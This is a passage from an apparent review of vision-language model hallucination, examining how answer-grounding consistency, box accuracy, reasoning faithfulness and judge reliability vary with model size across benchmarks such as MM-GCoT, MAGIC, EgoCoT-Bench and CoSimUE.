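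Some of the smaller losses may be real. *iVGR* (2026), a study of a model that can reason in plain text or with explicit boxes, shows two questions that the model got wrong only when it wrote boxes. On one, it boxed only some of the computers on a table, so its count was too low. On the other, it located a storage container correctly but misread the hazard numbers on the label. Writing boxes first can thus hurt an answer, either by making an early mistake harder to correct or by taking effort away from reading. But these are two selected failures that both ended in a wrong answer, and they would not explain a model that gets one answer in 329.

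Box accuracy is more informative. In grounding-first order, it rises with size in the Qwen family, from 68.1% to 72.6% to 75.4%. The 72B model can therefore find most of these objects, but it found barely half as many when asked for the box after answering.

Wu and colleagues attribute the largest models' poor scores to overfitting, but they did not test this. Their published examples suggest a more specific explanation. In two answer-first cases, Qwen2.5-VL-72B answers correctly, then boxes a region that shares the target's attributes but is not the target. In this order, the model has to locate what it has just answered, and the answer to an Attribute question may be only a colour. A model that has answered "white" might therefore box something else white. That would still be an inconsistency between answer and box, but a milder one than never having found the target.

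### Could the scorer have misread the boxes?

As the paper plate example showed, a box with the right corners can fail if the scorer expects a width and height. Models also differ in their units. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, says the model gives positions in pixels of the input image. But *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025), a study of how models refer to objects in unusual settings, describes the same model's coordinates as running from 0 to 1, and those of Molmo, another open model, as single points on a scale from 0 to 100. For Qwen3-VL, the next generation, Hugging Face's *qwen-vlmbench* reports a scale from 0 to 1,000 and warns that comparing these coordinates directly with pixel annotations makes every IoU wrong.

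If the plate photograph were 500 pixels wide and 375 high, Qwen2.5-VL would give the plate's corners as about [265, 196, 399, 261]. A scorer that used the 0-to-1,000 scale would place the box well to the left of the plate and above it, with no overlap. Resizing can cause a smaller discrepancy, because Qwen2.5-VL adjusts each side of an image to a multiple of 28 pixels, so this photograph might become 504 × 364. Confusing the original size with the resized one would move a box by at most 11 pixels, which would matter mainly for small objects.

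A conversion error affecting the whole Qwen family cannot explain the 72B model's result. All three sizes use the same coordinates, and the scorer accepted most of the 7B model's boxes in both orders and three quarters of the 72B model's boxes in one order. Format could be the cause only if the 72B model switched formats when giving its box after the answer. That is possible, since the two orders use different prompts and the box comes in a second turn. The two examples of misplaced boxes show that at least some of the model's errors were real, but they don't show what share.

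The objection is harder to dismiss for the LLaVA families. Their box accuracy is below 17% in both orders, which could result from either a systematic conversion error or a real inability to draw boxes.

There is a similar doubt about InternVL2.5-78B's result. RefCOCO is a standard test in which a model draws a box around an object described by a short phrase. The Qwen Team reports a RefCOCO score of 93.7% for InternVL2.5-78B and 90.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On MM-GCoT with answer-first prompting, however, InternVL2.5-78B drew only 40.1% of boxes correctly, compared with 64.3% for the Qwen model. MM-GCoT questions are longer and refer to objects through chains of relations, so the models might be expected to rank somewhat differently. But a 24-point deficit for the model that did better on the simpler test suggests that prompts or output formats also affected the scores.

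### Sampling error and errors in the published figures

With 994 questions, and treating each response as an independent draw, the difference between two average consistency scores has a margin of error of about 5 points for the Qwen and InternVL models and about 3.5 for the LLaVA models. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation for the 17.8-point fall from Qwen 7B to 72B. InternVL's 6.8-point fall from 38B to 78B is only just outside the margin. Two of the rises, from 7B to 13B in LLaVA-1.5 and from 8B to 38B in InternVL2.5, are small enough to be noise.

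The paper by Wu and colleagues also contains two errors, neither of which changes its conclusions. The discussion gives LLaVA-OneVision-72B a consistency of 11.1%, but the table gives 15.8%. The table is right, since 15.8% is the average of the model's scores on the three splits and 11.1% is the 7B model's score. The discussion also puts the gap between the 7B and 72B Qwen models at 18.2 points instead of 17.8.

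Two entries in the tables are more worrying. With grounding-first prompting, LLaVA-OneVision-7B gets 38.0% of Object answers and 9.1% of boxes right, but its consistency is exactly zero. This means that about 125 answers and 30 boxes are correct, but never on the same question. If answers and boxes were unrelated, about 11 questions would have both right, and the odds of having none would be less than one in a million, so the zero is probably a mistake.

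InternVL2.5-78B has the same Attribute scores for boxes (41.8%) and consistency (33.1%) in both prompting orders, although its answer accuracy differs. The match could be a coincidence or a copying error. If the error is in the answer-first scores, the family's drop at 78B might be smaller or larger than it appears.

### What else changes with size

Even a clean measurement isolates the effect of size only if the models in a family differ in nothing else. Qwen2.5-VL comes fairly close. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, all three models use the same 32-layer vision encoder design and merge image patches in groups of four, so the language model receives the same number of image vectors at every size. The difference in size comes from the language model, whose vectors grow from 2,048 numbers in the 3B version to 8,192 in the 72B version. Its number of layers doesn't always increase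 with size, since the 7B model has 28 and the 3B model has 36.

This matters for the account in which a strong language model overrides a comparatively weak encoder. Qwen2.5-VL is close to an ideal test case because its encoder stays fixed while its language model becomes much larger. If the account is right, the 72B model should rely more on expectation and less on the image. Its high rate of correct Object answers with wrong boxes would fit that, but its success at finding objects when asked for the box first would not, unless the model detects the object but doesn't use that information when answering.

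In the Qwen Team's own tests, the 72B model locates objects better than the smaller ones. On the main RefCOCO validation set, the 3B, 7B and 72B models score 89.1%, 90.0% and 92.7%. The gain is larger on one test set of RefCOCO+, a version of the same test, where they score 74.1%, 76.9% and 83.7%. Scores on MMStar, a broad test of visual questions, also rise, from 55.9% to 63.9% to 70.8%. MM-GCoT answer accuracy changes by only 3 points over the same range of model sizes. Its questions seem too easy, or too dependent on exact wording, to capture most of the larger models' gains.

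### The revised paper and newer models

In the abstract of the CVPR 2026 version, Wu and colleagues again conclude from twelve models that hallucination is not directly related to parameter count or general performance. The Papernotes summary of that version gives answer-first consistency on the revised test as 56.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 38.8% for the 72B model, both almost unchanged from the earlier version. The InternVL2.5 scores changed more, to 39.2% for the 38B model and 36.6% for the 78B. The gap between those two has shrunk from 6.8 points to 2.6, which is within sampling error. That leaves Qwen2.5-VL as the only family in which the largest model clearly does worse than a smaller one.

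No one appears to have published MM-GCoT results, including answer-grounding consistency scores, for Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 or any model released in 2026.

The nearest substitute asks models to locate objects but not to answer questions. In *GroundingME*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 1,005 detailed descriptions and asked for a box around the matching object. They chose crowded, high-resolution pictures containing several objects of the same type, and the typical target covers about 1% of the image. They also included descriptions that match nothing, for which the correct response is no box. The best model, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, scored 45.1%.

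Larger models generally did better on this test. Qwen2.5-VL rose from 15.1% at 7B to 26.9% at 32B and 29.6% at 72B, the reverse of its answer-first order on MM-GCoT. InternVL3.5 rose from 3.3% at 8B to 17.1% in a much larger version. Li, Li and colleagues call scale "a critical factor", and the data support this for most kinds of description. On descriptions that depend on spatial relations, Qwen3-VL improved from 11.3% at 2B to 61.3% at 32B.

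But the larger Qwen3-VL models did not always score higher. The 4B model beat the 8B model overall, by 33.9% to 31.0%. On the 150 questions about very small objects, the 2B, 4B, 8B and 32B models scored 36.0%, 48.7%, 16.0% and 7.3%, so the largest model did by far the worst. On the descriptions that match nothing, all of these models scored zero with their reasoning mode switched off, because they drew boxes around things that did not fit the description.

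On simpler images the advantage of size can disappear. *GroundAnything* (2026) compares Qwen3-VL models on RefCOCO using an F1 score at the usual overlap threshold of 0.5. The 2B model scores 88.3, the 4B model 92.1, the 8B model 91.1 and the 32B model 90.3. The ranking changes at a much stricter threshold of 0.95, where the 32B model scores highest of the four with 34.5, against 32.8 for the 4B model. In the same comparison, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 82.4, nearly 8 points below its developer's reported validation accuracy. The two studies use different metrics, so these figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is larger than most differences between models of adjacent sizes in the same family.

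## Tests that check the reasoning steps as well as the answer

A model can answer correctly, draw a correct box and still give a false account of how it reached the answer. In an example from *MAGIC* (Wu, Seoh and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), a benchmark built on everyday photographs, a model must identify what is in the pot to the right of a person. It writes that a table is beside the person, a pot stands on the table, and the pot contains flowers. The answer is right, but the pot stands on the ground. If asked for a box around the flowers, the model might well draw it correctly, and MM-GCoT would count the response as consistent.

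Researchers can make three separate checks on a response like this:

- **Answer against box.** The box should contain the object that the answer is about. A box around the flowers would pass.
- **Answer against reasoning.** The answer should follow from the written steps. "Flowers" does follow from a pot on a table that contains flowers, so this passes too.
- **Reasoning against image.** The steps should be true of the picture. The step about the table is false.

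The tests in this section mostly check a model's reasoning against the image, either directly or through a reference text. None of them separately measures whether the answer agrees with the reasoning, although a later section covers training methods that reward such agreement. A model can get a perfect score for agreement while misdescribing everything in the picture, as long as its answer follows from its mistakes.

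### Right answers with weak reasoning

*EgoCoT-Bench* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 3,172 multiple-choice questions about 351 first-person videos of people handling objects, for example in a kitchen. The questions ask which object the person is holding, what state it was in earlier or what will probably happen to it next. The team started with a structured record of the objects, hands, actions and bounding boxes in each clip over time. People corrected the record, and a language model turned it into questions with reference reasoning. Reviewers then kept only questions whose answer, reasoning and evidence agreed.

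Each tested model gives an answer and its reasoning. Qwen-Max, a language model, compares the reasoning with the reference and scores it from 0 to 5. The benchmark's main addition is the spurious correct rate:

spurious correct rate = correct answers with a reasoning score of 2 or less / all correct answers

GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, at 4.3%, and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B the highest, at 24.7%. The most accurate model, Qwen3.5-27B, answered 71.3% of questions correctly, compared with 95.9% for people.

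The rate is closer to a check of the reasoning against the video than to a measure of consistency between answer and reasoning, which is how Dai and colleagues describe it. Reasoning that misdescribes the video scores badly even if it leads logically to the chosen answer, because it doesn't match the reference.

The benchmark covers four families in several sizes:

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Answer accuracy (%) | Spurious correct rate (%) |
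|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 14 | 53.9, 61.8, 62.0, 64.1, 64.1 | 13.3, 7.9, 9.6, 5.6, 5.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | 4, 8 | 60.8, 60.8 | 9.6, 24.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 8, 30, 32, 235 | 65.4, 64.6, 67.1, 65.9 | 10.1, 7.3, 8.0, 11.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 27, 122, 397 | 71.3, 70.0, 70.1 | 7.3, 9.7, 10.9 |

Larger InternVL3.5 models mostly had lower rates, but larger models in the other families did not. In Qwen3.5, the rate rose by 3.7 percentage points from the smallest model to the largest, more than sampling error would explain, while accuracy hardly changed.

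However, "larger" is ambiguous for some of these models. The 122B and 397B versions of Qwen3.5 are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The 397B model uses 17 billion. The 27B model uses all of its parameters, so it is the largest of the three by parameters used per token, even though it has the fewest in total.

The two LLaVA models answer equally well, but the 8B model's rate is two and a half times as high. This jump is harder to interpret because very terse reasoning would also get a low score, so the larger model doesn't necessarily misdescribe more videos.

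### Choosing the evidence without drawing a box

To draw a correct box, a model must know which object matters and give accurate coordinates for it. MAGIC removes the need for coordinates. Its 698 test questions come from GQA, and each photograph already has numbered boxes drawn on it. Some boxes mark relevant regions, which the team identified from GQA's object annotations and from eye-tracking records of people who answered correctly, and the rest mark irrelevant regions. The model writes its reasoning and cites boxes by number.

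The region score, MAGISCORE, is an F1 score that combines precision (the share of cited boxes that are relevant) with recall (the share of relevant boxes that the model cites). In the Qwen2.5-VL family, it rises from 43.2 at 7B to 59.2 at 32B and 63.4 at 72B, while answer accuracy rises from 55.3% to 63.3% to 66.1%. The 72B model fell behind the 7B model on MM-GCoT but does not here, which fits the view that its problem there was with drawing boxes. However, the gain from 32B to 72B came from citing more boxes, both relevant and irrelevant, so recall rose from 57.0% to 81.0% while precision fell from 73.9% to 60.8%.

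The region score also rose with size in InternVL2.5 and Aya Vision, but fell slightly in Gemma 3, from 67.7 at 12B to 66.5 at 27B. InternVL2.5's accuracy dropped from 50.0% at 8B to 40.7% at 26B, so better region scores did not always come with better answers.

QvQ-72B, a model trained to write long chains of reasoning, tends to go through every box in the picture. In one example it describes seven boxes before it returns to a question about a wooden bowl and a utensil. A box counts as cited even when the model mentions it only to rule it out. QvQ-72B's recall was 89.4% and its precision 47.4%. Citing every box lowers the F1 score only mildly. If a picture had three relevant and three irrelevant boxes, a model that cited all six would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%, which is higher than Qwen2.5-VL-72B's average F1.

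Models also attach true details to the wrong box. When asked about furniture, a Gemma 3 model correctly noticed a dark wooden piece under a television but placed it in box 2 instead of box 5. GPT-4o mini chose the right box and described the soap dispenser inside, but missed the painting in the same box. The region score cannot detect this second kind of error because it records only which boxes a model cites.

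Wu, Seoh and colleagues had people label 8,403 reasoning steps from four models as right or wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the highest share of correct steps, at 61.4%, but the lowest region score. Gemma 3 27B scored 66.5 on regions, but only 52.1% of its steps were right. Citing the right region and describing it correctly therefore seem to be different abilities. The comparison is rough because the annotators saw only one response per question, so they judged each model on different questions.

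The paper's claim that answer accuracy rises almost linearly with the region score is too strong. Across its 15 models, the correlation between region score and short-answer accuracy is only about 0.39. Without Llama 3.2-90B, which scored poorly on both, the correlation drops to about 0.18.

The benefit of size is clearer in a test of self-correction. Researchers inserted a false step into a model's reasoning and recorded whether the model corrected it as it continued. Qwen2.5-VL corrected the step in 35.0% of cases at 7B, 41.4% at 32B and 46.9% at 72B.

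TreeBench keeps the requirement to draw boxes, but compares all the boxes that a model writes during its reasoning with the annotated ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning*, built it from 405 multiple-choice questions about crowded, high-resolution photographs, in which the target objects cover about 3% of the image on average. The main results give answer accuracy and average box overlap together for three models, all with 7 billion parameters:

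| Model | Answer accuracy (%) | Average IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes-7B | 37.5 | 30.0 |
| Pixel-Reasoner-7B | 39.0 | 35.7 |
| TreeVGR-7B | 50.4 | 44.0 |

The models rank in the same order on both measures, but three models are too few to establish a relation, and Wang, Li and colleagues trained TreeVGR with a reward for box overlap. The averages also don't show whether correct answers came with correct boxes. OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy on the test, at 54.8%, but OpenAI does not release its full reasoning, so nobody outside the company can check its boxes.

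The size comparisons on TreeBench are based only on answer accuracy. Between the 7B and 72B versions, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 42.2% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 37.3% to 40.5% for LLaVA-OneVision. It rose from 38.8% to 46.4% between the 8B and 78B versions of InternVL3. With 405 questions, only the InternVL3 gain is clearly larger than sampling error. On the 85 questions that require imagining the scene from another viewpoint, the larger model did worse in all three families, and Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 20.0% to 11.8%.

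### Finding errors in a given text

A model that writes false steps might still recognise them when it reads them. *MM-CoT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability. It pairs each of about 5,600 photographs with four short chains of events, and each of 2,100 videos with five. Each chain has a starting condition, an event visible in the scene and an outcome. Only one chain in each set is both true to what is shown and logically sound. Every other chain breaks exactly one of these requirements, for instance by mentioning an absent object or an outcome that could not follow from the event.

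On the photographs, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the valid chain 68.1% of the time, more often than any other model, while people did so 87.6% of the time. In a harder multi-step version, the figures were 47.8% and 79.8%. A high score gives little evidence about the reasoning a model writes for itself, because the model only has to choose among existing chains.

MM-CoT shows a large gain between model generations at a fixed size, from 32.3% for InternVL3-8B to 54.2% for InternVL3.5-8B. The newer 8B model also beat Llama 3.2-90B, which scored 44.3%. MM-CoT does not test any model family at several sizes.

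Some of the lowest scores probably don't measure reasoning at all. Guessing among four chains should give 25%, but LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 6.3%. On the hardest videos, where guessing should give 20%, no model reached 9% and five scored zero. Unusable replies or a stricter scoring rule than the one in the paper could explain such results.

*GAVEL* (Gao, Hashimoto and Saito, 2026) tests whether a model can explain and locate errors in mismatched pairs of images and sentences. The pairs come from captioning models and image generators, and the test set has 5,606 sentences about 2,569 images. For each mismatch, people wrote an explanation and drew a box around the region that shows the error. GPT-5 rates the models' explanations, and the paper reports the ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

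| Model | Correct boxes (%) | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 10.3 | 44 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 15.8 | 52 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12.1 | 54 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 22.8 | 62 |
| GPT-5 | 17.4 | 70 |

The 30B models did better than the 8B models on both measures. GPT-5 gave the best explanations but located fewer errors than Qwen3-VL-30B at the usual IoU threshold of 0.5. GPT-5 was also the judge, so its explanation score deserves some caution. A model can evidently get better at locating errors without getting much better at explaining them. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on their training set, its share of correct boxes rose from 12.1% to 30.2%, but its explanation score rose only from 54 to 58.

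### Whether faithful reasoning leads to correct answers

In *Trace, Verify, and Correct*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined whether answers are less accurate when the reasoning contains false steps. They tested InternVL3.5-8B on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about real-world scenes. They split the model's reasoning into separate spatial claims, such as that one object is to the left of another, and labelled each as supported by the image, contradicted by it or inconclusive. The model answered 51.1% of questions correctly when the image supported every claim, and 34.4% when the image contradicted at least one.

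The gap of 16.7 percentage points is too large to be chance, but it does not show that the false claims caused the wrong answers. As with right answers and right boxes, a difficult photograph could explain both. Harder questions may also lead to longer reasoning, which gives a model more opportunities to make a false claim. Or the model may settle on a wrong answer early and then make the false claim to fit it. Even when the reasoning was faithful, almost half of the answers were wrong.

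A causal test would change the false step and hold the question fixed. Yang and colleagues come close to such a test with a correction system. It uses an object detector and a depth estimator to find the earliest claim that the image reliably contradicts, then has the same model revise its reasoning from that point. On a subset of RealWorldQA, the share of supported claims rose from 82.1% to 92.5% by human assessment, and answer accuracy rose from 45% to 57%. On a subset of GQA, the share of supported claims rose from 90.9% to 96.7%, and answer accuracy rose from 62% to 69%.

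Both subsets provide better evidence of cause than the original gap, because the questions stay the same. But the correction also gives the model a second attempt and new information from other vision systems. A second attempt alone can change the results. When the team asked models to reconsider without pointing to an error, InternVL improved while Qwen and Llama got worse. The team's automatic checker matched human labels on about 95% of claims, but most claims were true, and its F1 score on contradicted claims, which matter most here, was only 58.8%.

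### How far to trust a model judge

These tests rely on different kinds of scoring, and only some of it involves a model's judgement:

| Measure | How it is scored |
|---|---|
| EgoCoT-Bench spurious correct rate | Qwen-Max, using reference reasoning |
| MM-CoT chain selection | Answer key |
| MAGIC region score | Annotated boxes |
| MAGIC step accuracy | Human labels |
| MAGIC answers and self-correction | Qwen2.5-72B, using reference answers and corrections |
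| GAVEL location | Annotated boxes |
| GAVEL explanation | GPT-5 |
| TreeBench box overlap | Annotated boxes |

Judging is easier with a reference, because the judge mainly compares two texts. MAGIC's judge agreed with human labels on 91.5% of 698 final answers. Qwen-Max gave the same reasoning score as people on 75.3% of 2,800 EgoCoT-Bench responses and came within one point on 96.7%.

That is good agreement for an average score, but the spurious correct rate depends on a cut-off between 2 and 3, where a one-point disagreement changes whether a correct answer counts as spurious. About a quarter of the scores differed from human scores by at least a point, while the Qwen3.5 models' rates differ by less than four percentage points. The ranking of model sizes could therefore change under another judge if the disagreements affect some models more than others.

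Judges without a reference are much less reliable. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an image, a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones, on medical images, charts and pictures that tend to cause hallucination. The team kept each answer fixed and varied the explanation that came with it.

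The judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average when they saw no explanation, 29.7% when an ordinary explanation argued that the answer was right, and 28.6% when they saw step-by-step reasoning. Deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same effect as ordinary explanations. The judges also rejected fewer right answers, down from 23.3% to 12.6% with an ordinary explanation. Cai and colleagues conclude that explanations make judges more willing to accept any answer, with no clear change in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so most of the problem would be missed by measuring accuracy alone.

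Explanations affected larger judges less, but larger judges were not always better at catching errors. With an ordinary explanation, the share of wrong answers that Qwen3-VL-2B rejected fell by 39.6 percentage points, compared with 22.9 for the 8B model and 17.8 for the 32B. Yet the 2B and 32B models then rejected almost the same share of wrong answers, 27.1% and 26.0%. The 2B model had started higher because it rejected most answers, including 60.7% of the right ones. Telling judges to be conservative helped on average, but the effect ranged from a gain of 22.7 percentage points for Gemma 3-12B to a loss of one point for InternVL3.5-8B.

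Judges rejected fewer wrong answers when the explanation came with a box drawn on the image. In a separate set of 240 items based on GQA, Cai and colleagues drew a red box around the object named in the proposed answer. Twelve judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation, 57.5% with one, and 50.3% with both an explanation and a box. The boxes accurately marked the named object, but for the wrong answers, the question was not about that object.

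## Model size on other hallucination tests

On MM-GCoT, Qwen2.5-VL-72B was less consistent than the 7B model, mainly because it drew fewer correct boxes. Tests that need no boxes can show whether larger models also make more false statements about images. Larger models do somewhat better on several of these tests, but the gains are uneven, and switching to a newer version of a model often improves results more than switching to a larger size.

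### Object information as a predictor of POPE accuracy

In *Understanding Multimodal Hallucination with Parameter-Free Representation Alignment*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024) looked for properties that predict a model's accuracy on POPE-style questions. They compared ten models, five with a language model of about 7 billion parameters and five with one of about 13 billion. Besides size, they measured how much information about objects the image vectors hold when they reach the language model.

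Their measure, Pfram, starts from the idea that photographs of the same objects should have similar vectors if the vectors record which objects are present. It has four steps:

1. Take a set of photographs for which people have listed the objects, and count how many objects each pair has in common. Two photographs that both contain a person, a cup and a table have a similarity of 3.
2. Run the photographs through the model and compare their vectors. Each vector from one photograph is paired with its closest match in the other, and the average closeness is the similarity. A cup on the left of one picture can therefore match a cup on the right of another.
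3. For each photograph, find the 100 most similar photographs by object lists and the 100 most similar by vectors, and calculate the share that appears in both groups.
4. Average this share over all the photographs.

For n photographs, this gives:

Pfram = (1/n) × Σ (neighbours of photograph i found by both methods / 100)

A kitchen scene scores 0.30 if 30 of the 100 photographs closest to it by vectors are also among the 100 closest by objects. A second version of the measure also gives credit for ranking the neighbours in the right order. Neither version involves any training, so a high score cannot come from a classifier added on top of the model.

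Wang and colleagues used 638 photographs from AMBER, a hallucination benchmark, and samples of 1,600 from OpenImages, a large annotated collection. On AMBER, the ten models scored roughly 0.35 to 0.50, compared with about 0.16 for picking neighbours at random. On OpenImages, they scored roughly 0.24 to 0.32, compared with about 0.06 at random. The table shows how each property correlates with accuracy on 3,000 POPE-style questions about the same collections.

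| Property | OpenImages | AMBER |
|---|---|---|
| Object information (Pfram, two versions) | 0.78, 0.77 | 0.70, 0.65 |
| Match to one-sentence descriptions (two versions) | 0.35, 0.37 | 0.27, 0.26 |
| Type of connecting module | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Language model size (7B or 13B) | 0.14 | 0.03 |

The second row uses short descriptions written by GPT-4o instead of the object lists. Its correlations are much weaker, so general similarity between scenes does not explain the result for objects. Only object information has a statistically significant correlation on both collections.

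The low correlations for size are only weak evidence that size does not matter. With ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to reach the usual threshold for significance. The 95% interval around 0.14 runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.7, which is consistent with either a strong benefit from size or harm. The models also came from several developers, and one of them, RLHF-V, is a retrained version of another, Muffin-13B. Differences between families could easily hide the effect of moving from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters, and the results do not apply to models with 70 billion or more.

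The correlation for object information does not prove that better image vectors cause better answers, because a developer who trains a model well may improve both. Accuracy rankings also depend on the choice of photographs. LLaVA-1.5-7B had the fourth-best accuracy of the ten models on OpenImages but the second-worst on AMBER.

### The same family at two sizes

Comparing two sizes of one model removes many of these differences. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?* with a benchmark called CoSimUE, which tests three kinds of error. Co-occurrence errors come from expecting an object because it usually appears with another. Similarity errors come from confusing things that look alike. The third kind, which they call uncertainty hallucination, is a confident answer to a question that cannot be answered from the image.

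For the first two kinds of pairs, the team started with 500 MSCOCO photographs and made altered copies with FLUX, an image generator. For co-occurrence pairs, GPT-5 suggested objects likely to appear in each scene, and FLUX edited the photograph to fit a changed description. For similarity pairs, FLUX made small random changes while the description stayed the same. People checked the results and kept 502 edited images.

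Each question has opposite answers for the original and the edited image. For example, the answer to "Is there a seagull in the image?" might be yes for one and no for the other. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images. Random guessing would score 25%, and a model that always gives the same answer would score zero.

| Model | Language models compared | Co-occurrence pairs right (%) | Similarity pairs right (%) |
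|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | Vicuna-7B, 13B | 60.9, 62.4 | 71.8, 71.8 |
| InstructBLIP | FLAN-T5 XL, XXL | 9.2, 24.0 | 27.5, 39.1 |
| BLIP2 | FLAN-T5 XL, XXL | 30.9, 32.3 | 43.3, 31.0 |

XL and XXL are versions of Google's FLAN-T5 with about 3 and 11 billion parameters. The benchmark's published percentages fit totals of 338 co-occurrence pairs and 174 similarity pairs. If those totals are right, LLaVA-1.6-13B got five more co-occurrence pairs right than the 7B model and the same number of similarity pairs. The difference in co-occurrence scores is well within the sampling error of about seven percentage points.

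The larger InstructBLIP scored 14.8 points higher than the smaller one on co-occurrence and 11.6 points higher on similarity. The co-occurrence gain only brought it from far below the guessing rate to just under it, and it still gave the same answer to both images in 68% of all pairs. BLIP2, with the same two language models, gained almost nothing on co-occurrence from the larger one and lost 12.3 points on similarity.

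He, Zhou and colleagues conclude that model size has a limited effect, mostly on co-occurrence errors. "Limited" is fair, given how much the results differed across the three model families. The evidence for the link to co-occurrence comes mainly from InstructBLIP, which also improved on similarity.

### Newer versions against larger ones

LLaVA allows a more direct comparison because two versions of it come in the same two sizes. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports CHAIR_s, the share of captions with at least one invented object, for all four models. Scores for the same models appear in different parts of the CoSimUE paper.

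| Measure | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | LLaVA-1.6-7B | LLaVA-1.6-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with an invented object (%) | 51.0 | 49.2 | 38.1 | 30.2 |
| Co-occurrence pairs right (%) | 34.9 | 28.9 | 60.9 | 62.4 |
| Similarity pairs right (%) | 47.7 | 35.6 | 71.8 | 71.8 |

Lower is better in the first row and higher is better in the other two. LLaVA-1.6-7B did better than LLaVA-1.5-13B on every measure, though its language model is about half the size. At 7B, the newer version scored 26 percentage points higher than the older one on co-occurrence and 24 higher on similarity. Within LLaVA-1.5, the 13B model scored 6 points lower than the 7B model on co-occurrence and 12 lower on similarity. The 6-point drop could be chance, but the 12-point drop is slightly larger than sampling error would explain. The CoSimUE paper leaves this pair of models out of its size comparison.

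LLaVA-1.6 takes higher-resolution images than LLaVA-1.5 and was trained on better instruction data. He, Zhou and colleagues credit the two changes together because their comparison cannot separate them. When they changed only the resolution, by giving LLaVA-1.5-7B a 336-pixel version of its encoder, it gained 1.2 points on co-occurrence and 3.1 on similarity. The same change gave an older LLaVA gains of 1.8 and 3.0 points. Both models improved, but each gain amounts to only about four to six pairs. The paper's statement that better encoders "significantly" reduce similarity errors is therefore no better supported than a claim about model size would be.

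How much of the model developers trained had a clearer effect. mPLUG-Owl scored 6.8% on co-occurrence pairs after initial training, 17.5% when developers trained a small set of added weights, and 27.2% when they trained all the weights. LLaVA-1.5-13B improved less, from 22.2% with added weights to 28.9% with all weights trained. As with InstructBLIP, much of this improvement was at or below the level of guessing.

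How much a new version helps also depends on the test. *RE-ALIGN* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports HallusionBench and POPE scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B and for a LLaVA-1.6 model with Mistral-7B as its language model. The newer model had higher question-pair accuracy on HallusionBench (13.6% against 10.3%) and a higher score on adversarial POPE questions (86.4 against 85.1), but it answered fewer of the harder HallusionBench questions correctly (33.5% against 40.2%). The version change nearly doubled one CoSimUE score but made little difference on POPE, where both models already scored close to 90 on the easier questions.

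Pfram results may explain why a larger language model helps so little on these tests. Wang and colleagues calculated Pfram at successive layers and found that object information mostly builds up in the vision encoder, then levels off in the language model. If the encoder misses a small object, a larger language model has little information about it to use. InstructBLIP also lost object information between its encoder and its Q-Former, which fits the earlier concern that this kind of connecting module discards detail.

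When they compared encoders on their own, larger ones did usually hold more object information than smaller ones trained in the same way, except for SAM, an encoder trained to outline objects. CLIP encoders of the same size did better when they divided the image into more patches. But the training method mattered more than size or the number of patches. In its final layers, DINOv2, which learns from images without captions, held more object information than CLIP, which learns to match images with text.

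Training can also change the later stages without making the model larger. RLHF-V is Muffin-13B trained further on detailed human corrections. Although a comparison by size would not distinguish the two models, RLHF-V had slightly more object information than Muffin-13B in the upper layers of the encoder and clearly more throughout the language model.

### Allowing for caption length

The caption results are the best sign of a size effect in LLaVA. The share of captions with an invented object (CHAIR_s) fell by 7.9 percentage points from 7B to 13B in LLaVA-1.6, and by 1.8 points in LLaVA-1.5. But shorter captions tend to score better on this measure, and Lu and colleagues do not report the models' caption lengths.

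Another of their tests shows how much this could matter. They took LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions, which averaged about five and a half sentences on a related set of images, and deleted one sentence at a time:

| Sentence deleted | None | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with an invented object (%) | 51.0 | 49.8 | 49.6 | 47.0 | 39.4 | 37.0 |

Deleting the fifth sentence lowered the rate by 14 points, nearly twice the reduction from using the larger LLaVA-1.6. If the 13B model's outputs tended to be one sentence shorter, that alone could account for its advantage. CHAIR_i is less sensitive to length, but the paper does not report it for the 13B models.

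Limiting caption length makes captions more comparable but does not solve the problem. In *REVIS*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) limited captions to 64 tokens, and only 14.0% of an unmodified model's captions contained an invented object. They also tried to reduce hallucination by adjusting the model's internal activity, but when they pushed one version of this adjustment too far, the CHAIR scores dropped to zero because the model repeated itself endlessly or wrote nothing. A fair comparison of model sizes would need to report how many real objects each model mentions as well as how many it invents.

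Lu and colleagues also trained the 7B models to hallucinate less. They had each model insert sentences about absent objects into its own descriptions, then trained it to prefer the originals. The share of captions with an invented object fell to 38.1% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 28.8% for LLaVA-1.6-7B, both lower than for the 13B model of the same version without this training. The same caution about length applies, but for LLaVA-1.5, training helped about seven times as much as the larger size did.

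### Abilities that fall in the largest Qwen model

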